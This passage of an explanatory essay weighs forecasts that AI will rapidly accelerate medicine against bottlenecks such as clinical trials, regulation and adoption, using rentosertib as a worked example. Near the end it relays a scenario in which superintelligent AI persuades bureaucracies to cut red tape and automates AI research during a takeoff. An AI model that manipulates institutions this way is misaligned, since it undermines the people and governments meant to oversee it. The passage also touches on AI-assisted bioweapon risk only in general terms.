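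| Kenyan clinicians ignoring good advice | Explain its advice better | The clinician's freedom to ignore it |
| Rules requiring a doctor's signature | Help produce evidence for changing them | The political decision |
| Waiting for cancers to appear after screening | Find earlier signs to measure | Showing that those signs predict health |

### Limits that survive self-improvement

The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". They think benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. An AI that improved itself would speed up invention but not the slower stages that follow.

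The AI Futures Project replies that future AI may need far less testing because it will learn more from each example. Self-driving software took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. This is a good reason to doubt that there is a fixed limit on how fast AI can learn. But medical trials also exist to convince regulators, doctors and patients, so an AI that learns quickly would still have to be tested.

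In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI is improving very fast, and open-ended tasks.

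They still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change. Forecasts that very capable AI will arrive sooner don't refute this. If it arrives five years sooner and hospitals change no faster, the gap between its arrival and the change in hospitals grows by five years.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Amodei expects a much shorter lag for much more capable AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works alone for weeks. He predicts that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as humans alone would have made in 50 to 100 years.

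Amodei argues that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of biology's progress. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that having many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as frequent.

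He grants five limits on what intelligence can do:

- Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has.
- Some systems are too chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do.
- Nothing can break the laws of physics.

Because of these limits, Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year. He thinks AI will probably help build better AI, but this will matter less than people imagine because the other limits will still apply. Over time, he expects AI to find ways around some of these limits, for example by developing laboratory models that better predict how drugs will affect people.

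Kapoor and colleagues cite Amodei's prediction as an example of a view that often ignores bottlenecks. That is unfair to his essay, which spends pages on them. Amodei and his critics mostly disagree about how many years the bottlenecks will delay progress. In the interview with Patel, he guessed that AI companies' revenue might reach trillions of dollars one or two years after powerful AI arrives, or perhaps as many as five.

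### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Clinical trials are the hardest part of Amodei's forecast to defend. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through the whole process in about a year. He is partly right, because a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients. But the vaccine trials were also quick because COVID was spreading so fast that they soon had enough infections to compare.

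Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. AI could raise that rate a great deal, but researchers would still have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results.

Osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile, is Teslo's best example. Experiments on rats predict so well which drugs will work that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials (the large, late ones that companies need for approval) succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs are still in late-stage development. A Phase 3 trial for such a drug costs $500 million to $1 billion. It typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people and three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough of them to break a bone. Even if a drug prevented every fracture, researchers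 would still have to wait for fractures in the comparison group, though the trial would need fewer participants.

Amodei also argues that once a drug is approved, doctors and patients generally use it. If so, the slow uptake of diagnostic software is a poor guide to how drugs would spread. His claim is partly true, but effective drugs for high blood pressure have been cheap for decades, and most Americans with the condition still don't have it under control.

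### Rentosertib: ten times faster thinking

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug's history lets us estimate how much time faster thinking would save.

Most of the early dates come from Insilico Medicine's *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (2022) and *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. The company gave the first Phase 3 patient the drug in September 2026. In the company's announcement that month, the trial's lead investigator expected approval to take three to four years if things went well. The table uses the midpoint of that estimate. Its last two columns are hypothetical.

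| Stage | Dates | Months | Months if discovery were ten times faster | Months if trials were also redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Further laboratory and animal tests | February to November 2021 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tests in healthy volunteers | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 | 17 | 6 |
| Phase 2a, a small trial in patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 | 16 | Part of Phase 3 |
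| Gap before Phase 3 | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 | 25 | None |
| Phase 3 and approval | September 2026 to about March 2030 | 42 | 42 | 32 |
| **Total** | | **127 (10.6 years)** | **111 (9.2 years)** | **49 (4.1 years)** |

Making discovery ten times faster would save 16 months, or about 13% of the total. Even instant discovery would leave just over nine years. A tenfold speedup is also optimistic, because discovery included making the compounds and testing them in mice. Discovery normally takes two and a half to four years, according to Insilico Medicine (2026), and AI had already shortened it to roughly 18 months, a figure also given in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024).

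The gap between the two patient trials lasted longer than the discovery stage or Phase 2a itself. The company skipped an intermediate trial that would have made the gap even longer, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Some of the work in such a gap is also thinking, such as analysing results and planning the next trial. If the whole gap shrank tenfold too, the total would fall to about 88 months, or 7.4 years, but investors and regulators would also have to decide ten times faster.

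The redesign in the last column depends on three assumptions:

- Tests in healthy volunteers take six months, with less waiting between them.
- A single trial of 320 patients, the planned size of Phase 3, replaces both patient trials. Early results decide whether it continues.
- The trial recruits at 66 hospitals. According to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, Phase 2a enrolled 71 patients in nine months at 22 sites. At the same rate per site, 66 sites would need about 14 months to enrol 320. Treating the last patient takes another 12 months, and analysis and approval take six.

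This redesign would save 62 months, nearly four times as much as the faster discovery would. That estimate is optimistic, since a combined trial would probably start with several doses and need more patients. But most of the saving comes from removing the gap and recruiting at more hospitals, neither of which requires superhuman intelligence.

Governments could make some of these changes now. Teslo recommends Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee approves most studies and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Insilico ran its first human test there. Teslo also wants regulators to accept more early signs of benefit in place of outcomes that take years to measure. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib treats each patient for 52 weeks, so this drug could not meet Amodei's one-year estimate without a shorter trial. Measuring lung capacity after 12 weeks would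 save another nine months, but it might not show whether patients live longer. Qualifying a substitute measure can also be slow, and it took 12 years to qualify bone density as a substitute for fractures.

Rentosertib may also fail. In Phase 2a, the 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the plausible ranges for the two averages overlap.

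Amodei could still be right even if each drug takes nine years, because AI could design hundreds of drugs and companies could test them at the same time. A hundred trials of this size would need 32,000 patients, about 1% of the people in the world with the disease. The wait matters more when researchers have to learn from one drug before designing the next. Amodei thinks they will need "a few tries". In a decade, they could complete only one round at 9.2 years per drug, two at 4.1 years, and up to ten at one year. His forecast therefore depends heavily on changing how trials work, unless AI becomes so good at predicting trial results that one try is usually enough.

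### AI companies, governments and armed forces

AI can have large effects on society before it cures anyone. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are good at using their own latest models, face little regulation and don't need an insurer to pay. They could use AI to automate AI research while hospitals still run software from the previous decade.

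The slow uptake of AI in hospitals is therefore almost no evidence against a takeoff. How much AI speeds up work inside AI companies is much more relevant. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models made this work perhaps 15% to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. Patel was sceptical, citing a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. If Amodei's estimate was right, AI companies had fully adopted these tools and still saw only a modest gain, but that gain was growing fast.

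Medicine's slow uptake is weaker evidence about governments and armed forces. The AI Futures Project points to a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week, and to US Defense Department contracts with four AI companies worth $800 million in total. But a contract doesn't show that soldiers use the product, and governments have slow committees too, as England's chest-scan programme showed. Armed forces have rivals, though, which gives them a reason to hurry that most hospitals lack.

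The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help remove the remaining obstacles, partly by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This could greatly shorten the political delays. Utah relaxed its prescribing rules within months even without superhuman persuasion. But persuasion cannot shorten a 52-week treatment. A takeoff could therefore transform AI research and perhaps warfare years before most patients noticed any benefit.

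### Harm can need far fewer users

Slow diffusion delays benefits much more reliably than it delays harm. Lowering a country's death rate requires thousands of doctors to use a good tool for a large share of their patients, while a terrorist attack may need only one small group. If 100 million people can use a model, and one in ten million of them is both willing and able to kill many people with its help, then ten people could do so, however rarely everyone else uses it.

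Narayanan and Kapoor's point that risks come mainly from deployment is little reassurance here, because they also accept that deployment can happen overnight. An attacker doesn't need a randomised trial, a billing code or a hospital committee's approval. Some harm could even begin inside an AI company before it releases the model.

Attackers face some of the same limits that slow down medicine. Someone making a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, get experiments to work, and wait for cells to grow. Other risks, such as mass unemployment and the loss of doctors' skills, depend on wide use of AI, so they would come more slowly if AI spread slowly.

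In the interview, Patel worried that a patchwork of state laws would block benefits that are slow to arrive, such as better mental health care, without addressing the most serious dangers. Amodei would loosen many rules on health uses of AI and speed up drug approval, because he expects AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the current process. He would also tighten safety rules quickly as evidence of particular dangers appears. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts that our institutions are mature enough for the power they are about to get. He told Patel that people would make mistakes and learn to govern the technology if they had a hundred years to adapt, but that it is all happening too fast.

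Kapoor and colleagues want much more work on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But many defences have to spread through the same slow institutions as AI's benefits. If someone used AI to design a new virus, researchers would have to test a vaccine, factories make it, and health services deliver it. By Amodei's estimate, getting the COVID vaccine to everyone took a year and a half, which was unusually fast.
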